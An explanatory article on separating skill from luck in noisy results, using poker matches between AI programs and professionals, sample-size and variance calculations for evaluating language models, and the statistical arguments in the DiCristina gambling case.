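# Telling AI skill from luck when outcomes are very noisy

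## How can chance hide a difference in ability?

In many tasks, the outcome of one attempt depends on luck as well as ability. A strong poker player can lose for weeks, and a poor trading strategy can make money for a year. Telling skill from luck means estimating from such results how well a player or system would do on average. Gamblers, statisticians and courts have all faced this problem. People who test AI systems now face it too, because language models produce their answers partly at random and long tasks have many points where chance can affect the result.

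In late 2016 the professional poker player Dmitry Lesnoy played 3,000 hands against a program called DeepStack and finished ahead in chips, though the program was almost certainly the better player. In *DeepStack* (2017), Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, who built the program, corrected the score for the luck of the cards and found that DeepStack should beat Lesnoy by a wide margin in the long run. They point out that the better player can lose a short match by getting weaker cards or bluffing at the wrong moments.

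The realised result is the number of chips an agent won or lost. The expected result is the average outcome the agent would get over infinitely many plays under fixed conditions, and this is the most useful meaning of "skill". An evaluator can't observe the expected result and has to infer it from a finite number of realised results.

### Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em

Much of the best evidence on this problem comes from poker. In "heads-up" poker, two players play a long series of separate hands. Before each hand, the dealer puts in a small forced bet and the opponent puts in one twice as large, called the big blind. Each player gets two private cards, and then there is a round of betting. The dealer then turns three shared cards face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each deal. A player can fold, which gives up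 the hand and everything already in the pot, call, which matches the opponent's bet, or raise it. "No-limit" means that a player can bet up to their whole stack of chips. If nobody folds, both players show their cards, and the pot goes to whoever can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones. In the version researchers use, both players start every hand with 200 big blinds regardless of earlier results, so each hand is a new sample of the same game.

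Stakes vary, so poker players measure winnings in big blinds per hundred hands, or bb/100. Someone who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100. Professionals consider 5 bb/100 a sizeable margin, but that is only a twentieth of a big blind per hand, and a player can win or lose two hundred big blinds in a single hand. Lesnoy finished 8.7 bb/100 ahead of DeepStack, but after correcting for luck, DeepStack is estimated to have won by 41 bb/100.

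Chance can hide better play even in a single hand of poker. *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, by Billings and Kan, gives an example from limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes and the unit is the "small bet". Alfred holds an ace and a king, and Betty holds a seven and a six. After four shared cards (king, five, three, ten), Alfred has a pair of kings and Betty has nothing. She can win only if the last card is a four, and 4 of the 44 remaining cards are fours. It is a four, so Betty makes a straight and Alfred loses 11 small bets, although Billings and Kan's analysis rates his decisions about one and a half small bets better than hers.

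### Measuring the noise

Billings and Kan also ran matches between a program that always calls and one that always raises. The pot therefore always reaches the same size, and every game ends with one program winning 7 small bets from the other or, about 4% of the time, in a tie. Neither program has an edge, so the expected result is exactly zero.

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single outcome from the average. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average of the squared distances. Here the squared distance is 49 in about 96% of games and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 47.0 and the standard deviation is 6.86 small bets per game.

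The standard error is the typical error of an average over *n* plays. It is smaller than the standard deviation because good and bad luck partly cancel. They cancel slowly, though. When plays are independent their variances add, so the total over *n* plays has *n* times the variance of one play and only √*n* times the standard deviation. Dividing the total by *n* to get the average leaves

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

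After 100 games between these two programs, the standard error is 0.69 small bets per game, and after 400 games it is 0.34. Halving the error takes four times as many games, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Even 100,000 games leave a standard error of 0.022. In the two matches of that length that Billings and Kan show, one program came out ahead by 0.026 and 0.030 small bets per game, and the first graph climbs so steadily that anyone would take it for superior play. Both results lie within one and a half standard errors of the truth, which is zero. The second match even contains a stretch of 10,000 games that one program won at about 0.25 per game. For scale, Billings and Kan put the gap between a professional and a mediocre player at roughly 0.06. (The stretch is the steepest part of the graph, picked out afterwards, so it is more extreme than a typical 10,000 games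 would be.)

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed average to 1.96 above it, and intervals built this way cover the true value in about 95% of repetitions. For DeepStack against Lesnoy, the raw interval is −8.7 ± 75.3 bb/100, which ranges from a loss of 84 to a win of 67. The chip counts from three thousand hands are therefore compatible with either one being much the stronger player. The interval implies that the standard deviation of a single hand was about 21 big blinds, some four hundred times the twentieth of a big blind that a professional hopes to win per hand.

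In one test in *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each language model played 100 hands against a poker program called Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged +1.5 big blinds per hand, while OpenAI's far larger GPT-5 averaged −0.7. If results varied from hand to hand about as much as in Lesnoy's match, each average has a standard error of about two big blinds per hand, so the gap between the models could easily be due to the cards alone.

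Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, makes a convenient example, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works through the first half of it. For outcomes that are simply right or wrong, with success probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A model that solves half the problems therefore has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If two such models each face their own separate set of 164 problems, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, and the observed gap has to reach 11 points before it counts as significant at the usual 5% level. Now suppose the true gap is 5 points. The test will detect it only about 15% of the time. Even a true gap of 11 points would go unnoticed in half of all attempts. "No significant difference"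 from a test this weak says very little about whether the models differ. (Running the calculation in reverse gives the number of plays a comparison needs.)

### Where the noise comes from

Chance enters a test of an AI system through the environment, the model's own sampling, and the evaluator's choice of tasks or opponents. Separating these sources matters because repeating the test reduces the noise from only some of them.

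In poker, the environment's randomness comes from the shuffled deck. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists slow responses, tool errors and timeouts among the sources of such randomness in tests of agents (language models that act through software tools over many steps).

The model's own sampling is an easily forgotten source of chance. A language model draws each next fragment of text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Agents still vary from run to run when the "temperature" is set to zero, even though that setting tells the model to take the most likely fragment every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software repairs and reported standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points even at temperature zero. The same system's score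 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, while published improvements are often only 2 or 3 points. On long tasks, an early mistake can determine everything that follows. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two runs of the same task.

Chance also enters through the choice of tasks. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Each model always gives the same answers, so rerunning the test would not change the scores. But a different 100 questions of the same kind would typically change each score by about 5, so B's lead of 2 is no evidence that B is better at such questions in general.

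Rerunning the same tasks averages away luck in the environment and in the model's sampling. It leaves the choice of tasks untouched. With *N* independently chosen tasks and *K* runs of each, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{N},$$

where *V*<sub>tasks</sub> is the variance between tasks and *V*<sub>runs</sub> the variance between runs of the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives both numbers for Anthropic's Sonnet model on 87 tasks: 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs. A single pass through the tasks then has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Endless reruns would bring it down to 4.1. Doubling the number of tasks and running each one once would bring it to 3.2. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to know how Sonnet does on work of this kind should mostly buy new tasks.

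When two models attempt the same tasks, a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between questions cancels out of the difference in their scores. The noise that remains is mostly variation between runs, which reruns do remove. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, the gap needed for significance falls from 11 points to 8 when both models answer the same problems, and to between 2 and 4 when the evaluator also averages over many runs.

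The size of the error depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A benchmark can also have fewer independent tasks than questions. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage gets them all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found cases where allowing for such clusters made the standard error more than three times the naive one.

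### Skill under stated conditions

An agent's expected result depends on its situation, as Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. Their agents had to find a published scientific model, get it running and apply it to data from astronomy or genomics. The researchers varied the information the agent received, its reasoning, the instructions to check its work, the time limit and the size of the underlying language model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times per task. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, and the other 46% came from differences between configurations.

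Within that 46%, information about the task mattered more than any other factor, including model size. Longer time limits raised the largest model's average score and lowered those of the two smaller models, perhaps because a weaker agent with more time continues with a bad approach until it has something to submit. When the researchers tried Claude Sonnet 5 instead, time became the most important factor. Any claim about how good a model is at this task therefore needs to specify the instructions, tools and time limit.

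Poker tests of language models differ in the same way. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) sets each model against one fixed, very strong program, with a standard prompt and no outside tools, and treats every hand as a separate event. In *Game Arena* (2026), the models play one another and receive a record of all earlier hands in the match, so a model that is good at spotting an opponent's habits can exploit them. A model could therefore deserve a different rank in each test, even though the cards and rules are the same.

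A program's expected result can also depend on the length of play. Billings and Kan describe Vexbot, which learns its opponent's weaknesses as it plays and often needs thousands of games to do so. Its expected result over the first five hundred games therefore differs from its expected result over a hundred thousand.

Opponents may matter most, because poker players don't fall into a neat order of ability. A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Billings and Kan illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who plays paper 40% of the time and rock and scissors 30% each, the best reply is to play scissors every time, which wins 0.10 units per game on average. But always playing scissors is also one of the worst strategies, because an opponent who notices can win every game by playing rock.

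A measurement can be very precise and still miss what the evaluator wanted to know. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly consistent but wrong. In poker, a precise measure of how two programs fare against each other can miss their exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to the opponent best equipped to beat it. Moravčík and colleagues report that two leading programs, Slumbot and Act1, were within 2 bb/100 of each other in direct play. A search for their weaknesses found ways to take at least 402 bb/100 from Slumbot and 330 from Act1, several times what a player loses by folding every hand. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, note that the second and third best programs in that year's computer poker competition were both more exploitable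 than a strategy of always folding. Playing more hands between Slumbot and Act1 would have measured their difference more precisely without revealing these weaknesses. Provost and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own benchmark. Its opponent doesn't adapt, so the benchmark penalises moves that lose money outright but not a predictable mixture of otherwise sound moves.

Wiedmann and colleagues give the clearest example from outside poker. One of their tasks gave agents 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions and access to a specialist astronomy model that was weaker than the agents' own language model. The language model scored 96.7% on its own, but the agents consulted the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. Because that average comes from over two thousand runs, it reliably measures how the agents perform in this set-up, but it underestimates the language model's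 knowledge of astronomy by 28 points.

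## How many games does it take to tell two players apart?

An evaluator who knows how noisy a single game is can calculate before a match how many games are needed to reveal an edge of a given size. Telling strong poker players apart usually takes hundreds of thousands of hands, more than were played in any of the famous matches between programs and professionals.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose one player has a true edge of *d* per game and single games have a standard deviation of σ. The evaluator will name a winner if the average over *n* games is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero (the usual 5% level). If the match is just long enough for *d* to equal 1.96 standard errors, the evaluator will identify the better player only half the time, as with the 11-point gap on HumanEval.

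For 80% power the edge has to clear the threshold with room to spare. In 20% of matches the average falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of its true value, so the edge has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing the standard error as σ/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{\text{confidence}} + z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2,$$

with 1.96 and 0.84 as the two *z* values. Someone who wants 99% confidence and 90% power would use 2.58 and 1.28, which nearly doubles *n*.

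The edge is squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the number of games needed. If two programs each play the same third opponent instead of each other, the total also quadruples. The difference between their averages has twice the variance of either average, so each program needs 2*n* games, compared with *n* games in all for a direct match.

### Working out the noise from Libratus and Claudico

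In January 2017 a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four professionals who specialise in that game. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by its developers Brown and Sandholm, reports that Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand (14.7 bb/100), with a P value of 0.0002. The P value is the probability that equally good players would finish at least this far apart by luck. This one corresponds to a result about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 0.040 big blinds per hand. Multiplying by √120,000 gives a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds for a single hand (13.7, or 14.4 if the test was one-sided and counted only luck in Libratus's favour).

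A figure of 14 is low for no-limit poker. DeepStack's chip counts against professionals imply about 24, and *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports 26 for games between programs. The way the organisers dealt the cards probably explains part of the difference. The professionals played in pairs, with one receiving the same cards that Libratus held against the other (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*). When the program got good cards at one table, a human got them at the other, so much of that luck cancelled out. The 14 is therefore best treated as the noise that remains after a simple correction for luck. The figure for a match with fresh cards at every table is probably closer to 24.

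Here is how many hands each level of noise requires, at 95% confidence and 80% power:

| True edge | Standard deviation 14 | Standard deviation 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bb/100 | 38,000 | 113,000 |
| 10 bb/100 | 154,000 | 452,000 |
| 5 bb/100 | 615,000 | 1.8 million |
| 2.5 bb/100 | 2.5 million | 7.2 million |
| 1 bb/100 | 15 million | 45 million |

The row for 5 bb/100 matters most because that is a realistic edge for a strong professional. Detecting it takes 615,000 hands, or 650,000 if the standard deviation is 14.4 instead of 14. At Libratus's pace of 6,000 hands a day, a match that long would take over a hundred days.

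The figure of 14 is consistent with an earlier match. In 2015 Claudico, also from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals by 9.16 bb/100 over 80,000 hands, again with mirrored cards. With a standard deviation of 14, the standard error of that match is 4.95 bb/100 and the loss is 1.85 standard errors from zero. The loss should therefore pass a two-sided test at the 90% level, which requires 1.64, and fail at the 95% level, which requires 1.96. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports both of these results. Any standard deviation between about 13 and 16 would fit them.

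The Claudico match was too short to show reliably which side was better. With 80,000 hands, the chance of detecting an edge reaches 80% only when the edge is about 14 bb/100, nearly three times what professionals call sizeable. Even if the humans' true edge was the 9.16 bb/100 they won by, the match had slightly less than an even chance of showing it at the 95% level. The result still favours the humans, since the 95% interval runs from a Claudico loss of 19 bb/100 to a win of about 0.5 bb/100.

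Professionals judge one another on far fewer hands. Ganzfried mentions two challenge matches of 15,000 hands each, in which Dong Kim beat Nick Frame by 13.87 bb/100 and Doug Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 24.67 bb/100. If those hands were about as noisy as DeepStack's, the standard error was nearly 20 bb/100 and neither win was statistically significant. Polk's win would have been significant only if the standard deviation was below about 15 bb per hand. Polk may well have been the better player, but the score alone is weak evidence of that.

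### What the matches cost

| Program | Date | Hands | Prize money | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | April–May 2015 | 80,000 | $100,000 | −9.2 bb/100 |
| DeepStack | November–December 2016 | 44,852 | C$8,750 | +49 bb/100 |
| Libratus | January 2017 | 120,000 | $200,000 | +14.7 bb/100 |
| Pluribus | June 2019 | 10,000 | $50,000 | +5 bb/100, corrected for luck |

Kim, Polk, Jason Les and Bjorn Li each played 20,000 hands against Claudico at a casino in Pittsburgh. The chips had no cash value, so prize money gave the players a reason to try. Each received at least $10,000, and the top three shared the rest of the prize money according to how far they finished ahead of the fourth.

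For the Libratus match, Spice reports, the professionals agreed to play more hands specifically to improve the chance of a significant result. They played for more days and at two tables at once. Nobody knew in advance how large the edge would be, or even which side would have it: betting sites put the odds at four or five to one against Libratus. An edge of 14.7 bb/100 needs only about 71,000 hands for 80% power, so 120,000 turned out to be plenty. Had the edge been half as large, the match would have needed 285,000 hands and would probably have ended without a clear winner. (Methods that let an evaluator stop early without invalidating the result avoid some of this guesswork.)

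To test DeepStack, a poker AI, Moravčík and colleagues recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker. They asked each to play 3,000 hands over four weeks and offered cash prizes to the top three. Only eleven finished, but the total of 44,852 hands was still enough to show that DeepStack was better than the group, because it won by 49 big blinds per 100 hands. With a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand, an edge that large takes only about 19,000 hands to detect. Brown and Sandholm point out that these opponents did not specialize in heads-up play, which may partly explain the margin. For most of the eleven, chip counts over 3,000 hands could not show whether the player or DeepStack was better, so the individual results depended on AIVAT, a method of subtracting luck.

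Pluribus played six-player poker against five professionals each day, drawn from a pool of thirteen. Facebook AI (2019), which developed the program with Carnegie Mellon, used a version of AIVAT and estimates that this cut the number of hands needed roughly tenfold. After the correction, Pluribus won 5 big blinds per 100 hands. In Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Noam Brown, one of Pluribus's creators, says that elite professionals hope to win at roughly this rate against weaker players.

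The evidence for that win is weaker than it looked in the headlines. A one-sided test of whether Pluribus was profitable gave a P value of 0.021, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 bb/100. If the true edge was 5 bb/100, a repeat of the match would reach significance only about two times in three. Without the luck correction, the standard error would have been about 8 bb/100, and a player with a true edge of 5 bb/100 would lose money over 10,000 hands about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with Facebook AI's remark that top professionals commonly lose over that many hands.

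Measuring a program can cost far more than building it. Training Pluribus took less than $150 of computing, against $50,000 in prize money for the match. For Libratus, Brown, in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, puts the training at 3 million core hours, or about $100,000, which is half the prize pool. (Spice gives 15 million core hours, which at the same price would be $500,000.)

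Matches without human players also cost money. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, cite a cost of $0.07 to $0.30 per hand to run a language model as a poker player. At that rate, detecting an edge of 5 bb/100 without any luck correction would cost about $130,000 to $540,000.

### Why better players are harder to separate

In heads-up poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the players take turns as dealer. A perfect strategy therefore can't lose on average, and two perfect players would have no edge over each other. As programs approach perfect play, the edge between them shrinks towards zero, but the luck of the cards still affects their results.

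In Burch and colleagues' experiments with programs, the noise depended very little on the gap in ability. When a weak program played a million hands against a much stronger one, it lost by about 10 bb/100, and the standard deviation was 26.3. When it played a million hands against a copy of itself, the standard deviation was 26.0, and one copy finished 3.9 bb/100 ahead, which is close to a sizeable margin for a professional.

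The leading programs of 2016 were already close in strength. Brown and Sandholm report that their earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, beat its two nearest rivals by 1.2 ± 1.0 and 2.4 ± 2.0 bb/100. With a standard deviation of 14 bb per hand, it takes almost 11 million hands to detect an edge of 1.2 bb/100 with 80% power, about 150 times as many as are needed to detect Libratus's edge over the professionals.

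Developers face this problem long before a public match, because most improvements to a program are small. An early version of Libratus without its real-time search lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 0.8 ± 1.5 bb/100. After Brown and Sandholm changed how it handled rarely chosen moves, it won by 1.8 ± 2.1. If the two tests were independent, the improvement was 2.6 ± 2.6, on the edge of significance. Adding the search raised the margin to 6.3 ± 2.8, a clear win.

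In a second experiment, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. After correction for luck, Darren Elias lost 4.0 bb/100 with a standard error of 2.2, and Chris Ferguson lost 2.5 with a standard error of 2.0. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, lost 0.5 with a standard error of 1.0, so he could have been slightly better or slightly worse than Pluribus. If the true gap was 0.5, Loeliger would have to play about 157,000 hands to confirm it, even with the luck correction.

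### When hands are not independent

The sample-size rule assumes that each hand is an independent draw from one fixed contest. Resetting the chips after every hand helps, but it doesn't stop the players from changing. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* describes how Libratus's software identified the weaknesses that the professionals had exploited each day and repaired the top three overnight. The professionals studied together and began to bet more aggressively early in each hand to avoid the late stages, where Libratus was strongest. Libratus's win rate of 14.7 bb/100 is therefore an average over slightly different contests.

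Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that both sides adapted. They present their confidence figures as a way "to provide some intuition for the variance" and argue that a margin of this size over 120,000 hands is unambiguous anyway. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the true edge shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of τ, and each day has *m* hands. The variance of a day's average is then σ²/*m* + τ² instead of σ²/*m*, so the required number of hands grows by a factor of

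$$1 + \frac{m\,\tau^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With 6,000 hands a day and a σ of 14, daily shifts of 5 bb/100 increase the number of hands needed by only about 8%, while shifts of 18 bb/100 would double it. Even with the larger shifts, Libratus's win would be about 2.6 standard errors from zero and still significant. Claudico's loss, which already falls short of significance at the 95% level, would no longer be significant at the 90% level either.

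When the daily shifts are unknown, an evaluator can estimate their effect by block resampling. The evaluator divides the record into blocks, such as days or sessions, that are long enough to contain most of the dependence between hands. A computer then draws blocks at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original record, and calculates the average result. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of these averages gives a standard error that allows for dependence within blocks. If it is much larger than σ/√*n*, the hands were not independent and the simple formula understated the standard error. The method needs a reasonable number of blocks. Libratus's match contains 120,000 hands but only twenty days, so a standard error estimated from daily blocks would be rough.

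Dependence can also make the simple formula overstate the error. In a match with mirrored cards, good luck at one table tends to offset bad luck at the other, but the formula treats the two hands as unrelated. Putting both hands of a pair in the same block accounts for the offset.

Sometimes the rules of the game determine the block. DeepStack also played 28 "freezeout" tournaments, in which chips carry over from hand to hand until one player has none left. Burch and colleagues count each tournament as a single win or loss, however many hands it contains. DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, so its estimated chance of winning is 50%, give or take about 20 percentage points. A player who wins 60% of such tournaments would need to play roughly 200 to show an advantage with 80% power.

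Li and colleagues assume that hands are independent because they consider a fixed agent playing a fixed opponent. That is reasonable for a program that starts every hand afresh, but it fails for one that learns during play or receives a record of earlier hands, because a lucky guess about an opponent's habits can affect all the later hands. For such a program, the independent unit is a whole match that begins with a blank memory, so ten matches of a thousand hands provide ten independent observations.

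## How have courts decided whether skill or chance prevails?

Many gambling laws apply only to games of chance, so courts have had to decide how much luck a game can contain before it counts as one. They ask whether skill matters more than luck in the game as a whole, whereas an evaluator usually wants to know which of two players is better. Both have to work from long records of noisy results, and their conclusions depend heavily on how many hands they consider.

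### The legal tests

In *United States v. DiCristina* (2012), the federal judge Jack Weinstein had to decide whether poker is mainly a game of skill. His opinion surveys the tests that American states use and records a long statistical argument between two experts.

Under the predominance test, a game is a game of chance if chance contributes more to the outcome than skill does. Weinstein put the dividing line at 50%. New York's criminal code has a lower threshold. It covers any contest whose outcome depends "in a material degree" on chance, even if skill is also a factor. In some states, any element of chance is enough. Connecticut's definition of gambling includes risking money for a gain that depends "in whole or in part" on chance. Arizona's covers bets on the result of any game of skill or chance.

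| Test | A game played for money is gambling if | How courts have classified poker |
|---|---|---|
| Predominance | chance contributes more than skill | Not gambling (Weinstein); gambling (North Carolina, Pennsylvania) |
| Material degree | chance matters to a material degree | Gambling (New York) |
| Any chance | chance plays some part | Gambling (Colorado) |
| Stakes alone | players bet on the result | Gambling (Arizona) |

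Poker can therefore pass one test and fail another on the same facts. Weinstein held that poker is mainly a game of skill but still gambling under New York law. Courts applying the same test can also disagree, as the first row shows.

### The evidence in DiCristina

Lawrence DiCristina and his partners ran a poker club on Staten Island, where they offered no-limit Texas hold'em and kept 5% of each pot. Prosecutors charged him under the Illegal Gambling Business Act, a 1970 federal law against organised crime. The Act lists nine examples of gambling, including bookmaking, roulette wheels and lotteries. DiCristina argued that poker was too different from these to count because skill predominates in it.

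Weinstein treated this as a question of law and didn't let the jury hear the expert evidence. The jury convicted DiCristina, but Weinstein set the verdict aside after hearing experts from both sides. He read the Act as covering only games in which chance predominates. Because courts must resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, he required the government to show that chance probably predominates in poker, so DiCristina would have won even if the expert evidence had been evenly balanced.

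The defence expert was Randal Heeb, an economist who also plays in national poker tournaments. He analysed 415 million hands of no-limit hold'em played on the website PokerStars between April 2010 and March 2011.

Heeb first compared how different players did with the same starting cards. One of his examples is a king and a nine of different suits, which weak players tend to overvalue. If another king appears, they have a pair of kings, but they win little when nobody else has a good hand and lose a lot to an opponent who holds a king and an ace. Heeb ranked players by their results with all other starting cards and split them at the median. The upper half won more, or lost less, with the king and nine than the lower half.

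This is good evidence that skill matters, because luck with other cards wouldn't help anyone play a king and a nine. But it doesn't show that skill matters more than the cards, and Heeb accepted that the cards matter more in a single hand.

For his second analysis, he randomly divided the data into two groups. In the first group, he used regression, which fits a formula to data, to relate players' win rates to 240 statistics about how they played. He compared these to baseball statistics such as how often a batter swings at the first pitch. He then applied the resulting skill index to the second group, where players with higher predicted skill won more.

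Heeb then calculated how often a player from the better half of the index would be ahead of a player from the worse half. After 240 hands, about eight hours of live play, the better player was ahead 76% of the time. The figure reached 90% after about 900 hands and 95% after about 1,400. When he compared the top 10% of players with the bottom 30%, the better player was ahead 88% of the time after 240 hands.

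These numbers are far smaller than the 615,000 hands needed to detect a professional's edge of 5 bb/100, mainly because Heeb compared groups that were very far apart. In the $5/$10 game, even players between the 51st and 75th percentiles of predicted skill lost roughly 15 to 45 bb/100, and those below them did worse. A gap ten times as large takes only a hundredth as many hands to detect. Heeb's standard, being ahead 95% of the time, was also easier to meet than an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead.

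Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, criticise Heeb for measuring playing style and winnings on the same hands. He built his formula on one group of players and tested it on another, but luck could still affect both measurements within the second group. Someone dealt strong cards will probably raise more often and also win more money. Some of that luck would then be counted as skill in the index, and the better half would look more reliably better than it was. Measuring style in one period and winnings in the next avoids the problem. The criticism doesn't affect Heeb's comparison of players with the same starting cards, since he ranked them on one set of hands and scored them on another. Potter van Loon and colleagues' own estimate is that skill predominates after about 1,500 hands.

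### How 75% became the dividing line

Being ahead 76% of the time is not the same as a game being 76% skill. A player with no advantage at all would be ahead half the time. To turn one number into the other, Heeb imagined that skill alone decides a share *S* of contests and chance alone decides the rest. The better player always wins when skill decides and wins half the time when chance does. The better player's probability of winning is therefore

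$$P = S \times 1 + (1 - S) \times 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5\,S.$$

If skill and chance are equally important, *S* is 0.5 and *P* is 75%, so on this measure skill predominates when the better player wins more than 75% of the time. Rearranging gives *S* = 2*P* − 1, so the 76% that Heeb found after 240 hands corresponds to a skill share of 52%, just above the 50% threshold.

The table extends the calculation to other lengths of play. The rows for 240, 900 and 1,400 hands use Heeb's figures. The others are estimates that take his result at 240 hands and assume independent hands and a constant edge. (The same assumptions predict 91% at 900 hands and 96% at 1,400, close to what Heeb found.)

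| Hands | Better player ahead | Share of skill by Heeb's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 4% |
| 30 (one hour) | 60% | 20% |
| 240 (one long session) | 76% | 52% |
| 900 | 90% | 80% |
| 1,400 | 95% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 99% |

By this measure, poker changes from a game of chance to a game of skill after about 220 hands, or a little over seven hours. The rules are the same before and after that point, so the formula must describe a contest of a certain length between certain groups of players, rather than a fixed property of poker. Between two professionals with a true edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands and a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand, the better one would have a 75% chance of being ahead only after about 36,000 hands, or some 1,200 hours at a live table.

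The formula also relies on an artificial model, because no real contest is decided entirely by skill or entirely by chance. A different model of the mixture would give a different dividing line. Other measures of skill exist, including some that use Elo ratings, which rank chess players. The government disputed Heeb's conclusions but not his calculations, and Weinstein accepted that skill accounts for more than half of the outcome after 240 hands.

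### The government's objections

David DeRosa, the government's expert, was an econometrician who had never played poker. He hadn't received Heeb's data, so he offered no analysis of his own and asked only whether Heeb's results supported the conclusion.

He argued that the proper unit is a single hand. A golfer has to play all the holes, but a poker player can leave the table at any time. Each new deal is also independent of earlier ones, like a spin of a roulette wheel. To make the same point, the prosecutor described a weak player who bets everything on a seven and a two and beats a strong player who calls with a pair of aces. Heeb agreed that this would happen about one time in eight and that the winner could then go home with the money. DeRosa added that 1,400 hands would take more than 46 hours, which he thought was longer than an average player would play.

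Heeb replied that a baseball pitch takes skill too, although nobody could prove it from one pitch. In his view, poker is a game of skill on every hand, and the large sample is needed only to show it. Weinstein agreed and looked at how people played at DiCristina's club. One witness went twice a week and usually stayed for four or five hours. At 30 hands an hour, that is about 270 hands a week, enough to pass Heeb's threshold.

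The baseball comparison shows that skill can affect a single hand, which DeRosa hadn't denied, but it doesn't show that skill *outweighs* chance in a single hand. Heeb had already conceded that the cards matter more than skill at that scale. DiCristina's case therefore depended on judging poker by the session or by the week. That seems reasonable for a club with regular customers, but it is a choice about what to measure, and more data wouldn't have settled it.

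DeRosa also estimated from Heeb's graph of win rates that about 95% of online players lose money, and asked how play that loses money could be skilful. He argued that if a player with a negative expected result makes a profit in one session, the profit must come mainly from luck.

Heeb answered that the relevant comparison is between players and that the rake caused many of the losses. In the $5/$10 game, 28% of players finished the year in profit, and 37% would have done so without the rake. Even then, fewer than half would have profited because the best players take a disproportionate share of the winnings. Weinstein added that nobody concludes that chess is a game of chance, even though most people who enter chess tournaments lose their entry fee.

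This reply is convincing. An organiser could make every chess player lose money by raising the entry fee, and the better players would still win their games. DeRosa was right about the lucky session, but the same reasoning applies in reverse to a strong player who loses one. Luck still seems to affect many players' results after a year. Heeb said that only the top 6 to 8% on his graph were good enough to win consistently, yet 28% finished ahead. Some of the others may have had skills that the index missed, but many were probably just lucky, especially those who played few hands.

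DeRosa's best objection was to Heeb's graph of the year's ten biggest winners and ten biggest losers. The winners' totals rose almost continuously, which Heeb took as a sign of skill. DeRosa simulated 1,000 players who each tossed a fair coin 100,000 times, winning or losing the same amount on each toss. He then graphed the ten who had won most and the ten who had lost most. The result looked strikingly like Heeb's graph, with some players apparently winning all year and others losing all year.

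If 1,000 players each bet one unit on every one of 100,000 fair coin tosses, the standard deviation of a player's total is √100,000, or about 316 units. The top ten players will on average finish about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, or some 840 units ahead. On average they gained about 210 units in each quarter of the tosses, so their lines on a graph climb fairly steadily. Picking the winners after the event will produce a graph like this whether or not the players have any skill.

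Heeb conceded the point about the graph and ran a better test. He identified the winners and losers, then looked at how they did afterwards. The poker winners generally kept winning and the losers kept losing, while the coin-tossers' earlier results did not predict their later ones. This persistence of results from one period to the next is much stronger evidence of skill than a steadily rising line.

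The government noted that one of the bottom ten players later earned more than three of the top ten, and that the least successful of the top ten lost more than at least four of the bottom ten. But these exceptions reverse only about seven of the hundred possible pairings between the two groups, while pure chance would reverse about fifty. They show that a good deal of luck remained, which is why the government called chance "material" in poker. That would have been a strong argument under New York's test, but Weinstein was applying the predominance test.

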